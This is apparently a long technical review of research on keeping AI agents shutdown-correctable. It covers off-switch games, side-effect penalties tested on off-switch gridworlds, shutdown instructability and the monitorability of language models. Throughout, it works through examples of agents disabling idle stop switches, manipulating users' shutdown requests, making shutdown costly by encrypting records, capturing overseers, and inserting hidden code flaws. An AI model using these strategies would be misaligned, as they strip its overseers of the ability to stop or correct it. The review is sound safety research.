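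If the agent could tell her which code it has, it could always wait, and she could make the right choice in every case, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that always waiting is among the best plans if the human knows everything the agent knows, or if the agent can tell her everything. They also prove that the agent never needs to wait if it knows everything she knows.

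Garber and colleagues show that giving a person more information can make an agent defer to her less. In a variant where the person's version number is 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, the agent always waits if she can see only the first digit. If she can see the whole number, the agent runs one of its two kinds of code without asking. The average value rises from 1 to 4/3, but she makes fewer of the decisions. Letting the agent send one more kind of message can also change it from always waiting to hardly ever waiting.

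These agents bypass people only when that produces a better result by the shared measure of value. Garber and colleagues argue that this can still be a concern, because the measure may leave out things people care about. Their examples also show that a company that gives people a better dashboard can't assume the agent will leave more decisions to them. Their game has since become a test for other designs, including Nayebi's, which makes access to the off switch part of the agent's objective.

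### Two agents that would each wait alone

*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) extends the off-switch game to several agents and finds special cases in which uncertainty still makes them defer. Agrawal and colleagues show that agents may not defer when they are together, even if each would defer alone.

In their example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and a manager can stop either of them. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 if it runs alone, and the other's to be worth −0.48. If both run, they share a budget, so the result is 40% of the first campaign's value plus 60% of the second's. With σ and β equal to 1, each agent would wait for the manager if the other were switched off, because 0.48 is just below the limit of 0.5. When both are on, they expect the following values, with the first agent's expectation given first:

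| | Second agent launches | Second agent waits |
|---|---|---|
| First agent launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| First agent waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

The first agent does better by launching, whatever the second agent does. The second agent's best reply is to launch too, so both bypass the manager, even though each expects a better result if both wait. The first agent launches because waiting would let the manager run only the other campaign, which it thinks would lose money.

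Agrawal and colleagues prove that if the joint value is the sum of the separate values, agents that defer individually also defer as a group, however many there are. But a small interaction can change this. If an agent's action has an expected value of 0.4 and acting together adds 0.15, the action is worth 0.55 when the other agent acts. That is above the limit of 0.5, so the agent no longer defers. A company that tests its agents one at a time would miss this.

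The model has only one human, and the agents choose simultaneously without communicating. Agrawal and colleagues think communication might help the agents agree to wait, though the agents might also mislead each other. The example also relies on each agent being optimistic about its own campaign and pessimistic about the other's. The agents might correct these views if they could compare evidence.

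### Whether deference should depend on the agent's reasons

Defenders of the approach can reply that an agent should sometimes overrule people, and that it can use its uncertainty to decide when. A fixed rule to keep the switch within reach would apply equally to an engineer and a toddler. Clark cites a result by Milli and colleagues that an agent can serve imperfectly rational people better by acting on their underlying preferences than by following their literal instructions. If an agent says it is 99% sure and is right 99% of the time, people who err 5% of the time get better results on average by letting it act.

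Hadfield-Menell and colleagues want an agent's uncertainty to be accurate rather than as high as possible, because an overconfident agent is hard to correct. An agent that is less sure than its evidence warrants defers more but is less useful, and it loses more usefulness when it has more actions to choose from.

Suppose the agent is 99% sure its action is good, and people err 5% of the time. Acting is worth 9.7 and waiting about 9.4, so a fixed rule that makes the agent wait loses about 0.3 points. But if the agent is overconfident and the true probability is only 0.9, acting is worth 7 and waiting 8.45, so the rule gains about 1.45 points. The rule is worth having if the chance of such overconfidence is above about 17%. If the true probability could be as low as 0.6, a chance of about 4% is enough.

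A defender could answer that the agent should account for this possibility itself. An agent that gave a 20% chance to being overconfident would lower its estimate from 99% to about 97% and wait without needing a rule that told it to. The disagreement is therefore about whether designers can build an agent that takes its own possible faults into account. Carey thinks this would require the agent to be uncertain about everything that could matter, which is too much to compute, and that people need a shutdown button most when the agent's designers have overlooked something.

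Benavoli and colleagues argue strongly for uncertainty, but for shutdown they rely instead on giving the shutdown instruction absolute priority over the agent's other tasks. No gain on a task, however large or certain, can then justify evading the instruction.

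## Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation tested on an off-switch

Giving shutdown absolute priority protects the off-switch, but designers would have to think of everything else the agent might damage, such as its log or the operator's access. Researchers who study side effects have instead tried penalising an agent for closing off possibilities of any kind, hoping that this also protects people's ability to correct it.

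A side effect is damage that an agent does because nobody told it to avoid it. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare a robot that breaks a vase standing in its shortest path with one that breaks eggs to make an omelette. A ban on irreversible acts would prevent both. A penalty can be large enough to make the robot walk around the vase but small enough to let it make the omelette. At each step, the agent receives

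r − β × d(s; s′),

where r is the reward for the task, s is the current state, s′ is a baseline state, d measures how far s departs from s′, and β is the weight of the penalty.

### Counting the states an agent can still reach

The simplest choice for d is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline state. But any irreversible act then brings the maximum penalty, so an agent that has to break one vase has no reason to spare a hundred others. Relative reachability instead measures how much harder it has become for the agent to reach each possible state. The reachability of a state x from s is

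R(s; x) = max over π of E[γᴺ],

where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from s to x under the policy π. If γ is 0.99, a state three steps away has a reachability of about 0.97. A state that the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. With n states in total, relative reachability is

d(s; s′) = (1/n) × Σ over x of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

This calculation for the migration example uses START as the baseline, ignores discounting and assumes nobody presses stop. From START, the agent can reach six of the seven states, all except HALTED. From SLOW, it can reach only SLOW and DONE, so it has lost four states and its penalty is 4/7. From DETACHED, it can reach DETACHED, SLOW, DONE and LOCKED, so it has lost two states and its penalty is 2/7. The penalty for unplugging the stop channel is therefore half the penalty for leaving it alone, because the formula counts the states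 the agent can still reach, and it can reach more from DETACHED than from SLOW.

### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Attainable utility is the most an agent could obtain, from a given state, if it pursued a given reward function. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed attainable utility preservation, which penalises an agent for changing this amount. The designers supply some auxiliary reward functions R₁, R₂, … in addition to the task reward R. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the attainable utility for Rᵢ if the agent takes action a in state s, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. Then

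- Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|;
- Scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅);
- the agent's reward = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s).

Suppose there are two auxiliary rewards, and an agent that does nothing could still earn 10 from the first and 6 from the second. An action that changes these amounts to 4 and 8 has a penalty of 6 + 2 = 8 and a scale of 10 + 6 = 16. If the weight λ is 0.67, the agent loses 0.67 × 8/16 = 0.335 points for taking the action.

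The auxiliary rewards can be random. Designers don't know which goal they will want the agent to pursue after a correction, but broken equipment makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the right one. In a gridworld where the agent had to push a crate aside without wedging it in a corner, five random auxiliary rewards were enough. Relative reachability is roughly a special case of attainable utility preservation, with one auxiliary reward for reaching each state and a penalty only for decreases.

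### What counts as the normal course of events

Both penalties need a baseline, and each of the three usual choices can make an agent behave badly.

| Baseline | Reference point | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The state in which the agent began | The agent takes a dish off a sushi restaurant's conveyor belt so that no customer can eat it |
| Inaction | The state that would exist if the agent had never acted | The agent rescues a vase from a conveyor belt, collects its reward and puts the vase back to fall and break |
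| Stepwise inaction | The state that would exist if the agent had skipped only its latest action | The agent ignores damage that appears later, unless it also looks ahead |

The sushi problem arises because a starting-state baseline also penalises changes that the agent didn't cause. If a customer eats the dish, nobody can restore the starting state, so the agent has an incentive to stop the customer. The inaction baseline removes this incentive, since the customer would have eaten the dish anyway. But it penalises the agent for as long as a vase it rescued stays whole, because the vase would have broken without the agent. The stepwise baseline penalises each change only once, when the agent makes it, so the agent can't reduce its penalty by undoing the rescue.

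Looking ahead means using a model to simulate what happens if the agent does nothing further. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it lands, the stepwise baseline already includes the breakage. A simulation run from the moment of the drop shows the damage. In tests by Krakovna and colleagues, both relative reachability and attainable utility preservation avoided the sushi and vase failures when they used the stepwise baseline and looked ahead.

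Designers must also decide whether to penalise only decreases in what the agent can do, or increases as well. Nobody minds if an agent becomes better able to do what people want, but Turner and colleagues write that "we also must remain able to implement the correction". An agent that hides in the factory to avoid being shut down can do far more than it could if it were shut down, so a penalty on decreases alone would leave hiding unpenalised.

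### The off-switch gridworld

Turner and colleagues tested this in a small gridworld called Correction. At each step, the agent can move up, down, left or right, or stay still. It earns 1 point for reaching a goal square, which ends the episode. The off-switch also ends the episode after two steps, unless the agent disables it first by touching it. A yellow indicator appears one step before shutdown and turns red at shutdown.

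The agent cannot reach the goal without disabling the off-switch. Turner and colleagues used a score hidden from the agent, which gave 1 point for reaching the goal and deducted 2 for disabling the switch. An agent that did both therefore scored −1, and the best possible score was 0, for leaving the switch alone and accepting shutdown.

The agents with an attainable utility penalty had 30 auxiliary rewards, each giving every state a random value between 0 and 1. The discount factor was 0.996 and the penalty weight λ was 0.67. The agents learned their attainable utilities from 6,000 practice episodes. All the agents except the unpenalised learner and the "model-free" version also had a perfect model of the gridworld, which they used to plan nine steps ahead. The model-free version compared acting with doing nothing for a single step.

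| Agent | Baseline | Changes penalised | Off-switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attainable utility preservation | Stepwise inaction | All | Left alone |
| Inaction version | Inaction | All | Left alone |
| Decrease-only version | Stepwise inaction | Decreases | Disabled |
| Relative reachability | Inaction | Decreases | Disabled |
| Starting-state version | Starting state | All | Disabled, unless λ was above 1 |
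| Model-free version | Stepwise inaction, without looking ahead | All | Disabled, unless λ was above 1 |
| Unpenalised learner | None | None | Disabled |

Relative reachability and the decrease-only version failed because they did not penalise escaping shutdown, which increases what the agent can reach. Turner later wrote that relative reachability would also pass if it used the stepwise baseline and penalised all changes. The inaction version left the switch alone but failed a separate test, where it rescued a vase from a belt and then put it back. Only the full version passed all five of the study's gridworld tests.

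Krakovna and colleagues ran their own version of the off-switch test. With the inaction baseline, the agents disabled the switch when the penalty covered only decreases, but not when it covered all changes. With a starting-state baseline, all their agents left the switch alone, probably because disabling it was irreversible. This result may differ from Turner's because of the penalty weight. Krakovna and colleagues tried weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that gave the best score, whereas the starting-state version in the table had a weight of 0.67.

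They also found that the result depended on how a gridworld represents shutdown. In another gridworld, where an interrupted agent gets stuck in place and the episode continues, penalising all changes no longer reliably protected the switch.

### Why a one-step comparison fails

The model-free version penalised increases as well as decreases but still disabled the switch. To see why, suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 point for every step the agent stays on. With a discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch at the first step is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. Continued inaction should be worth almost nothing, since it leads to shutdown.

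Qᵢ(s, ∅) is the value of doing nothing for one step and then pursuing the auxiliary reward as well as possible. The agent can still stay on by disabling the switch at the second step, so doing nothing at the first step is worth 0.996 × 250 = 249. The penalty is therefore 1 instead of about 250. The full version avoids this error by simulating nine steps in which the agent does nothing after its first move. At the end, an agent that disabled the switch is still running, while one that didn't has been off for several steps.

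A rough calculation with this auxiliary reward reproduces the pattern in the table. Reaching the goal earns 1 point but ends the episode, after which the agent can't earn any auxiliary reward. The penalty for that step is then as large as the scale, so the agent loses 0.67 points and keeps 0.33. In the one-step and decrease-only versions, disabling the switch adds almost no penalty, so going to the goal is worthwhile. In the full version, disabling the switch adds a penalty of about 0.67 points, which brings the total to about −0.34, so the agent does better by accepting shutdown.

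The calculation also suggests why a weight above 1 stopped the agent from disabling the switch in the versions that otherwise failed. The penalty for reaching the goal is then larger than the reward, so the agent has no reason to disable the switch. Such an agent would be useless in most tasks, but it gets the best possible score in this gridworld because success means not finishing the task. By the same calculation, the full version would disable the switch if λ were below about 0.5.

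The test therefore can't show whether an agent would do useful work while leaving its switch alone. Hudson's newer gridworld, described earlier, comes closer to showing this. In versions where nobody can send a shutdown signal, Hudson found that agents with the transformed goal performed about as well as the others.

### The agent's options and people's options

The proposal about reachable states protects what people can do, but both penalties measure what the agent can do. In the off-switch gridworld, the agent can keep its options only by taking away people's ability to stop it. In other environments, the agent's options and people's ability to stop it may not be linked in this way.

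Suppose a loose cable has disconnected the stop channel in the migration example, and someone at the company is pressing the button. If the agent does nothing, it stays in DETACHED and keeps running. If it reconnects the cable, the press takes effect and the agent halts, so all its attainable utilities drop to zero. Attainable utility preservation gives this repair about the largest penalty it can give any action, because it penalizes departures from what would happen by default, even when the default leaves the switch broken. It therefore discourages the repairs that the 2015 criteria call for.

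The penalties also don't account for who holds the switch. Suppose the agent gives an intruder the password to the stop channel and locks out the company. If the intruder is as likely to press stop as the company was, the agent's attainable utilities may be the same as before. The penalty for the change would then be small or zero, although the company could no longer stop the agent.

### An idle switch costs nothing to disable

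In the gridworld, shutdown is always two steps away. Real off-switches are idle most of the time. Suppose the agent's model predicts that nobody will press the switch if the agent does nothing, and that the auxiliary rewards concern only the agent's work. The agent can then earn as much from each auxiliary reward with the switch as without it. The penalty for disabling it is

Σ |Qᵢ(s, disable) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| = 0.

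Like an agent with utility indifference, it will then disable the switch for even a tiny advantage, such as freeing capacity. The stepwise baseline doesn't help when people later try to stop the agent, because once the switch is disabled, the agent keeps running if it does nothing.

The penalty for disabling the switch is small when a press is unlikely. If the model assigns a 1% chance to someone pressing the switch during the period it simulates, disabling the switch raises the agent's expected attainable utility by about 1% of the scale. With λ at 0.67, the penalty is 0.0067 points, so an agent that gains 0.01 points by disabling the switch will still do so.

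The agent can also disable the switch before the press comes within range of its simulation. If it simulates nine steps ahead and expects a press in twenty steps, a working switch and a disabled one look the same in the simulation. Krakovna and colleagues propose averaging over all future steps instead. With a discount factor of 0.99, a press 100 steps away would then count for about 37% of its full effect. But this helps only if the model predicts the press.

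Auxiliary rewards that cover every detail of the world offer some protection. Some of them will happen to favour states in which the switch works, so an agent that destroys it will pay a penalty, as it would for breaking a vase. But the agent can avoid most of that penalty by disabling the switch reversibly. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, proved a limit on how much attainable utility can differ between two states when an agent can move from either to the other within k steps. For rewards between 0 and 1, the difference is at most

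(1 − γᵏ) / (1 − γ).

If the agent can unplug or reconnect the channel in one step, this limit is 1, while the largest possible attainable utility at γ = 0.996 is 250, so the agent incurs almost no penalty for leaving the channel unplugged. People can't stop the agent while the channel is unplugged, even if it could easily reconnect the cable.

Using a world in which the agent never acted as the baseline doesn't solve the problem either. People usually press a stop button because of something the agent has done. If it had done nothing, they would have had no reason to press it, so the baseline contains no shutdown.

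The kernel for forceable stops excludes DETACHED whether or not anyone is about to press the switch. A penalty can do the same only if it covers the switch itself, which is why *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* adds an auxiliary reward for a working switch.

### Larger environments and other baselines

Exact relative reachability requires a value for every pair of states, or a trillion values for a million states. Attainable utility preservation needs only one learned function for each auxiliary reward. In 2020, Turner and colleagues applied it to SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which an agent moves among living and dying cells and can disturb patterns by approaching them. A neural network compressed what the agent saw into a single number, which served as the only auxiliary reward.

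On a task where new cells appeared at random, the penalised agent earned 111% as much reward as an unpenalised agent and caused 39% as many side effects. On another task, it earned less reward than the unpenalised agent and still caused 63% as many side effects. When the researchers raised the penalty weight far enough, the agent stopped moving. These tests measured damage to green cells and didn't include an off-switch, so they show that the method can work in a larger world but not that it keeps an agent correctable there.

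Other researchers changed the baseline. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, imagine an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door behind it. After that, the broken vase is part of the baseline, so closing the door doesn't reduce the penalty. An agent that has to disconnect its stop channel for a minute to update it would likewise have no reason to reconnect it.

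Their alternative rewards the agent for remaining able to complete possible future tasks, but only those that would also have been possible if it had never acted. In four gridworlds, an exact version caused no side effects and didn't interfere with the sushi. In a fifth, the exact calculation ran out of memory, and a learned approximation caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent without the extra reward. In deterministic worlds, however, the method creates the same incentives as relative reachability with a penalty only for decreases, so it would probably fail the off-switch test for the same reason.

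The inaction baseline also brings back the vase problem, in which the agent undoes its own work. Krakovna and colleagues suggest rewarding the agent in every state where the task is complete, so that it has a reason to leave the vase safe. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that this gives the agent a new reason to prevent shutdown, because it keeps earning reward after finishing its task.

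They also point out that doing nothing isn't always safe. An agent driving a car on a motorway will probably crash if it stops steering, so a penalty with inaction as its baseline would measure side effects against a crash. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a possible alternative from a 2021 blog post by Vanessa Kosoy, in which the baseline is an agent that always hands the decision to a human. Kosoy proposed it for judging performance, but a side-effect penalty could use it too. For driving, this baseline would require a human ready to take the wheel.

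The penalty weight is also hard to choose. Designers often start with a high weight and lower it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that the range of useful weights can be very narrow, so the agent may go from doing nothing to causing damage after a single reduction.

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) gives the penalties a clearer purpose. It models a game in which the agent learns its true objective only after a delay, and shows that until then the agent should stay able to pursue a wide range of plausible objectives. But like the regret bound for agents that can return to their starting state, this result assumes that the correction reaches the agent. Turner says that the thesis that brings this work together contains no approach that reliably prevents AI agents from seeking power.

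### Penalties and checks for language-model agents

In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) apply these ideas to agents built on language models. They replace the attainable utilities with scores from weaker AI overseers and adjust the penalty weight according to how often the agent does harm. They tested the method on 300 programming problems, with an agent that had secret instructions to insert security flaws in about half of its most thorough solutions. When they set a target of 5%, flawed code got through in 5.0% of cases, compared with 55% without the penalty. The share of problems solved fell from 29% to 14.3%.

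This method controls how often harm occurs in the long run, and Overman and Bayati say that it is less suited to very rare catastrophes. That matters for an off-switch, because it would be a catastrophe to lose the last way to stop an agent even once. The method still requires a safe default action.

A penalty for specific harms can reduce them without eliminating them. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents did each other favours that sometimes harmed a team that wasn't present. Among favours designed as traps, a penalty reduced the harmful share from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the agents also granted fewer requests, 70.5% instead of 77.5%.

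People could also teach an agent which side effects matter. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) reports that this worked in four simulated settings. People could tell an agent that an idle switch matters, which a general penalty can't determine from the agent's own options. But they would have to think of the switch first, and general penalties were meant to make that unnecessary.

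Developers can also check each action before an agent takes it. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) traces this approach back to relative reachability and to agents that learned to recognise irreversible actions from the order in which events usually occur. *POLAR*, for example, looks for a sequence of actions that would undo what an agent is about to do, and scores how fully that sequence would undo it.

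Such a check doesn't depend on whether anyone is about to press the switch, so it could catch an agent that is about to destroy a switch nobody is using. But unplugging the stop channel would pass the check, because plugging it back in exactly reverses the action. If only the agent can plug it back in, people still lose the power to force a stop. *Revisable by Design* argues that better planning can't make an action easier to undo, and that developers have to change the agent's tools instead. For a stop channel, they would need to give people a way to reconnect it without the agent's help.

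## Shutdown instructability and the human at the end of the path

A stop channel that people can reconnect by themselves doesn't help if they never see a reason to use it. In the migration example, a stop is forceable from SLOW even if the agent has switched off the dashboard and the person on duty wrongly believes that everything is fine. Carey and Everitt worked out the conditions that the agent and the person must jointly meet so that being able to stop the agent protects the person. They call an agent that meets their conditions shutdown instructable.

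### Two decisions with a request in between

Their model has five parts, in a fixed order:

1. The agent makes a first decision, D₁, which stands for everything it does before the request.
2. The person asks for a shutdown (H = 0) or doesn't (H = 1).
3. The agent makes a second decision, D₂, such as whether to obey.
4. The agent and any helpers it has created shut down (S = 0) or keep running (S = 1).
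5. The person ends up with a utility U, where 0 is a neutral result.

The off-switch game assumed a rational or nearly rational human, but this model allows the human to respond in any way, including badly. The agent's first decision can affect both what the human asks for and whether a shutdown is still possible.

Carey and Everitt use the example of a chatbot trained to keep people talking for as long as possible. Half of its users value the conversation and half don't. Continuing is worth 1 to a user who values it and −1 to one who doesn't, and stopping is worth 0 to both. Left alone, a user asks the chatbot to stop exactly when she doesn't value the conversation. If the chatbot manipulates her, she asks for the opposite. It can also disobey her, for instance by opening a new chat window. Four of its possible policies give these results:

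| Policy | Obedient | User vigilant | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave her alone and obey | yes | yes | 0.5 |
| Leave her alone and never stop | no | yes | 0 |
| Manipulate her and obey | yes | no | −0.5 |
| Manipulate her and do the opposite of what she asks | no | yes | 0.5 |

The third policy does the most harm, even though the chatbot obeys every request. Users who value the conversation ask the chatbot to stop, and users who don't value the conversation let it continue.

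### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Write U₀ for the utility the person would get if the agent shut down. A policy is shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions, two of which (vigilance and caution) also appeared in the guarantees for the indifference methods:

- **Obedience:** P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. If the person asks for a shutdown, the agent and its helpers shut down. This covers even requests that she would never actually make.
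- **Vigilance:** if E[U | what she knows] < E[U₀ | what she knows], then H = 0. She asks whenever stopping is expected to be better, and may also ask more often than necessary.
- **Caution:** E[U₀] ≥ 0, so a shutdown is not expected to do harm.

Since stopping the chatbot is always worth 0, all four policies in the table are cautious. Only the first meets all three conditions. The user counts as vigilant under the fourth policy because the chatbot stops on its own whenever stopping would leave her better off, so she never fails to make a needed request.

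The conditions guarantee that the agent's expected effect on the person is not negative. To prove this, sort the situations in which she might find herself into two groups. In the first, continuing would be worse than stopping, given what she knows. Vigilance means that she asks for a shutdown, and obedience means that she gets it, so the result is the same as stopping. In the second group, continuing is at least as good as stopping. Averaging over both groups gives

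E[U] ≥ E[U₀] ≥ 0,

where the last step is caution. The guarantee concerns the average, so particular runs can still go badly. It also doesn't make the agent useful, since an agent that always shuts down at once can meet all three conditions.

### What vigilance and caution add to a forceable stop

Suppose the migration is worth 10 points to the company if the records arrive intact and −20 if the agent corrupts them, and the person on duty can't tell which is happening. If 40% of migrations corrupt the records, letting one run is worth −2 on average. A vigilant person would therefore stop every migration until she could tell whether the records were being corrupted. If a reassuring message from the agent persuades her to let them run, she isn't vigilant and the agent fails the condition, even though her button works. Vigilance depends on the true average given what she has seen, not on her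 estimate of it.

Vigilance does permit some ignorance. If only 10% of migrations corrupt the records, letting one run is worth 7 on average, so she can let them all run and still count as vigilant. With a working dashboard she would stop the bad ones, which would raise the average to 9. The agent can therefore meet the condition while withholding information worth 2 points to her.

Caution deals with agents that have made themselves indispensable. Suppose an agent encrypts the customer records and keeps the only key in its working memory, which a shutdown would erase. It then starts wasting the company's money. Letting it continue is worth −10, and stopping it is worth −50. The person on duty can still force a stop, and the agent would obey. But stopping it would make things worse, so the person can be vigilant without pressing the button, and the company loses 10 points. Caution excludes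 this plan because E[U₀] is −50.

However, U₀ also includes the good the agent did earlier. If the agent had first done work worth 60 points, continuing would be worth 50 and stopping 10. The plan would then pass the test for caution, although the company would still lose 40 points by pressing the button. To exclude such plans, designers would have to compare a shutdown with what would have happened if the agent had never encrypted the records, which again requires choosing a baseline.

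The three conditions together still allow some manipulation. Carey and Everitt imagine an agent that cures cancer and also manipulates a person into giving it more computing power. Vigilance doesn't require the person to stop the agent, because she is better off overall if it continues. The 2015 criteria would forbid the manipulation.

### When people change their minds

Turner suggested in 2020 that people want corrigible agents because their goals may change. Whatever they come to want, the agent shouldn't leave them worse off than if it had shut down. Turner called this non-obstruction, and Michael Dennis suggested in a comment that corrigibility might be the only way to achieve it.

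Carey and Everitt made the idea precise. A change of mind alters what the person values and may also alter when she asks for a shutdown. A policy is non-obstructive for a given set of such changes if E[U] is still at least E[U₀] after each one.

The chatbot that manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what she asks scores 0.5, as much as the honest chatbot, because it works out whether she values the conversation and stops if she doesn't. Carey and Everitt call such an agent shutdown aligned, because it stops whenever stopping would be better, regardless of what anyone asks. But suppose the user comes to care only about being obeyed, so that continuing is worth 1 if she wanted to go on and −1 if she asked to stop. The manipulative chatbot continues exactly when she has asked it to stop, which is half the time, so it averages −0.5. Shutting down would have been worth 0, and the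 honest chatbot still scores 0.5.

An agent that relies on its own reading of people can also misread them. In another of Carey and Everitt's examples, a person wants one of three items on a list, each equally often. The agent expects that if it manipulates her, she will name the next item on the list instead of the one she wants, so its policy is to manipulate her and correct for this. If it is right, the policy is worth more than 2/3. If she names what she wants despite the manipulation, the correction makes the agent choose wrongly every time, and the policy is worth −2/3. An agent that leaves her alone and does as she asks gets 2/3 in both cases.

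The main theorem states that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive for every change of mind that preserves vigilance. A change preserves vigilance if the person stays vigilant in every circumstance where she was vigilant before. This restriction leaves out some ordinary cases. Suppose a user enjoys a chatbot, so she has never needed to stop it. Later she starts to dislike it but keeps the window open out of habit. An agent that waits for her to ask it to stop won't help her, and the theorem doesn't cover her change of mind.

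One direction of the theorem follows from the earlier proof, since a person who stays vigilant and has an obedient agent does at least as well as if the agent had shut down. For the other direction, Carey and Everitt construct a change of mind that exposes any flaw in the policy. If the agent would ever ignore a request, they suppose that the person makes that request and regards being ignored as a disaster bad enough that shutting down would have been better. They treat a lapse in vigilance similarly.

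This is why the conditions demand certainty. No real person is certain to be vigilant, but the proof depends on disasters of unlimited size, and small lapses are tolerable when the stakes are smaller. Suppose the agent is obedient and cautious, and the person lapses 1% of the time, with each lapse leaving her at most 20 points worse off than stopping would. Her average result is still at least −0.2.

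Non-obstruction doesn't require caution. The agent that encrypted the customer records passes the basic test, because −10 is better than −50. A company could therefore have an agent that never does worse than a shutdown only because the agent has made a shutdown so harmful.

### An algorithm that needs the human's utility function

Both indifference methods produce shutdown-instructable agents only under strong assumptions. Carey and Everitt therefore propose choosing the policy with the highest expected task reward among those that meet the three conditions:

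maximise E[R] subject to P(the person is vigilant) = 1, P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1 and E[U₀] ≥ 0.

The algorithm finds a policy that meets the conditions if one exists, because its constraints repeat the definition. But vigilance and caution both depend on U, so the agent can't check a plan against them without knowing what is good for the person. If designers could write U down, they could have the agent maximise it directly and would have much less need for a shutdown request, although the request would still help if the person changed her mind.

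If designers get U wrong, the constraints will be wrong too. Suppose U omits customers' privacy. A migration that exposes customer records then counts as harmless, so a person who lets it run counts as vigilant, and the agent may hide the leak from her. People want to be able to correct an agent because they may have left out something like this. Carey and Everitt accept that an algorithm that takes the human's utility function as an input isn't a satisfactory solution.

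Computing the kernel for forceable stops requires knowing which states count as halted and which moves are possible, but not what people value. Vigilance and caution do depend on what people value, and designers would have to approximate them. For vigilance, Carey and Everitt suggest having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the person, training the agent to explain its consequences, and using interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, to detect lies. For caution, they suggest attainable utility preservation and related penalties. They expect some of these methods to fall short because certainty is a strict requirement.

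Obedience doesn't depend on what people value, but it requires a definition of shutdown that covers the agent's helpers and avoids the harm an abrupt stop can cause. Carey and Everitt write that, ideally, the agent would stop influencing the world and hand control back responsibly.

### A veto that nobody uses

An agent might keep the button working and obey every press, yet make sure nobody presses it. Clark divides people's power to stop an agent into capacity, which means the button exists and works, and propensity, which is how likely the people who hold it are to use it. The kernel for forceable stops protects only capacity. In the extreme case, an agent that lowers propensity leaves "a veto preserved in form but never exercisable in force".

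Suppose that full success is worth 100 points to an agent, that there is a 10% chance its overseers will stop it, and that a stop costs it 50. The veto then costs it d = 5 points on average. Clark considers four responses. The agent can accept the cost, make itself indispensable, influence the overseers or get rid of them. Compared with accepting the cost, the net gain from any of the others is

q × Δ − c − p × (d′ − d).

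Here q is the chance that the attempt succeeds, Δ is the part of d that success recovers, c is the loss from making the attempt, p is the chance of provoking a stop that wouldn't otherwise have happened, and d′ is the loss from such a stop. Suppose an influence campaign has an even chance of recovering 4 points, loses 0.5 points in the attempt, and has a 2% chance of provoking a stop that would lose 50. Its expected gain is 2 − 0.5 − 0.9 = 0.6 points, so it is worth trying.

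If the overseers initially had only a 2% chance of stopping the agent, it would lose 1 point to the veto. A campaign that recovered 0.8 points would leave it about 1.1 points worse off overall, so the agent would do better to comply. The incentive is therefore weak for an agent that people have little reason to stop, and it shrinks as an agent's influence over its overseers grows.

Even a correctly specified goal of human welfare doesn't remove the incentive to manipulate the people who hold the veto, because they are so few. Under Clark's assumptions, their loss of welfare deters the agent only if their share of the population is at least as large as the share of the goal's value that manipulation recovers. If a system serves eight billion people, at least 48 million of them would have to hold the veto to offset a gain of 0.6%. The comparison treats the goal's full value as equal to the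 population's total welfare, which Clark stipulates without evidence.

This argument depends on what the agent counts as welfare. If everyone is worse off when their overseers are no longer free to decide, the loss grows with the population, and the small number of overseers no longer matters. If the goal forbids manipulation outright, no gain can justify it. Clark accepts that the argument fails in both cases, and that these cases cover every developed philosophical account on which the autonomy of the governed matters. The argument still applies to cruder measures of welfare, which are easier to write down and train on.

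The agent must also have what Clark calls a settled goal, meaning that it sees no corrective value in oversight. This excludes agents unsure of their objective, which prefer to defer under the conditions of the off-switch game. An agent that is sure of its objective but knows it makes mistakes can also have reason to want oversight. If half of all stops lose it 50 points and the other half prevent errors that would have lost it 80, a stop gains it 15 points on average. Whether real systems have settled goals is disputed. The argument also doesn't apply to agents with incomplete preferences, such as those in Thornley's design.

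People may also stop using a veto because an agent has earned their trust. To tell trust from capture, Clark asks what would happen if the overseers always saw the agent's conduct accurately. If the agent's best policy would lose no value, the overseers hold back because of what it actually does. If it would lose value, the agent was benefiting from their false picture of its conduct. Clark connects trust with vigilance, and capture with the chatbot that manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what she asks. The chatbot that manipulates her and obeys seems a better match for capture, since her veto works every time but she uses it at the wrong moments.

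Trust and capture can look the same from outside, because in both cases nobody presses the shutdown button. The distinction also assumes that overseers can understand what they see. Clark points out that once overseers can't understand it, they have no informed basis for trust, even if the agent has deceived nobody.

### How well people can inspect current models

The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. A second AI model often monitors the agent by reading its actions, its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works), or both.

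*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make frontier models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute expected when it warned in May that oversight might erode. One of these properties is a model's need to write out its reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, the hardest problems earlier models could solve without written reasoning would take a strong student about 6 minutes, compared with about 40 minutes for a recent model.

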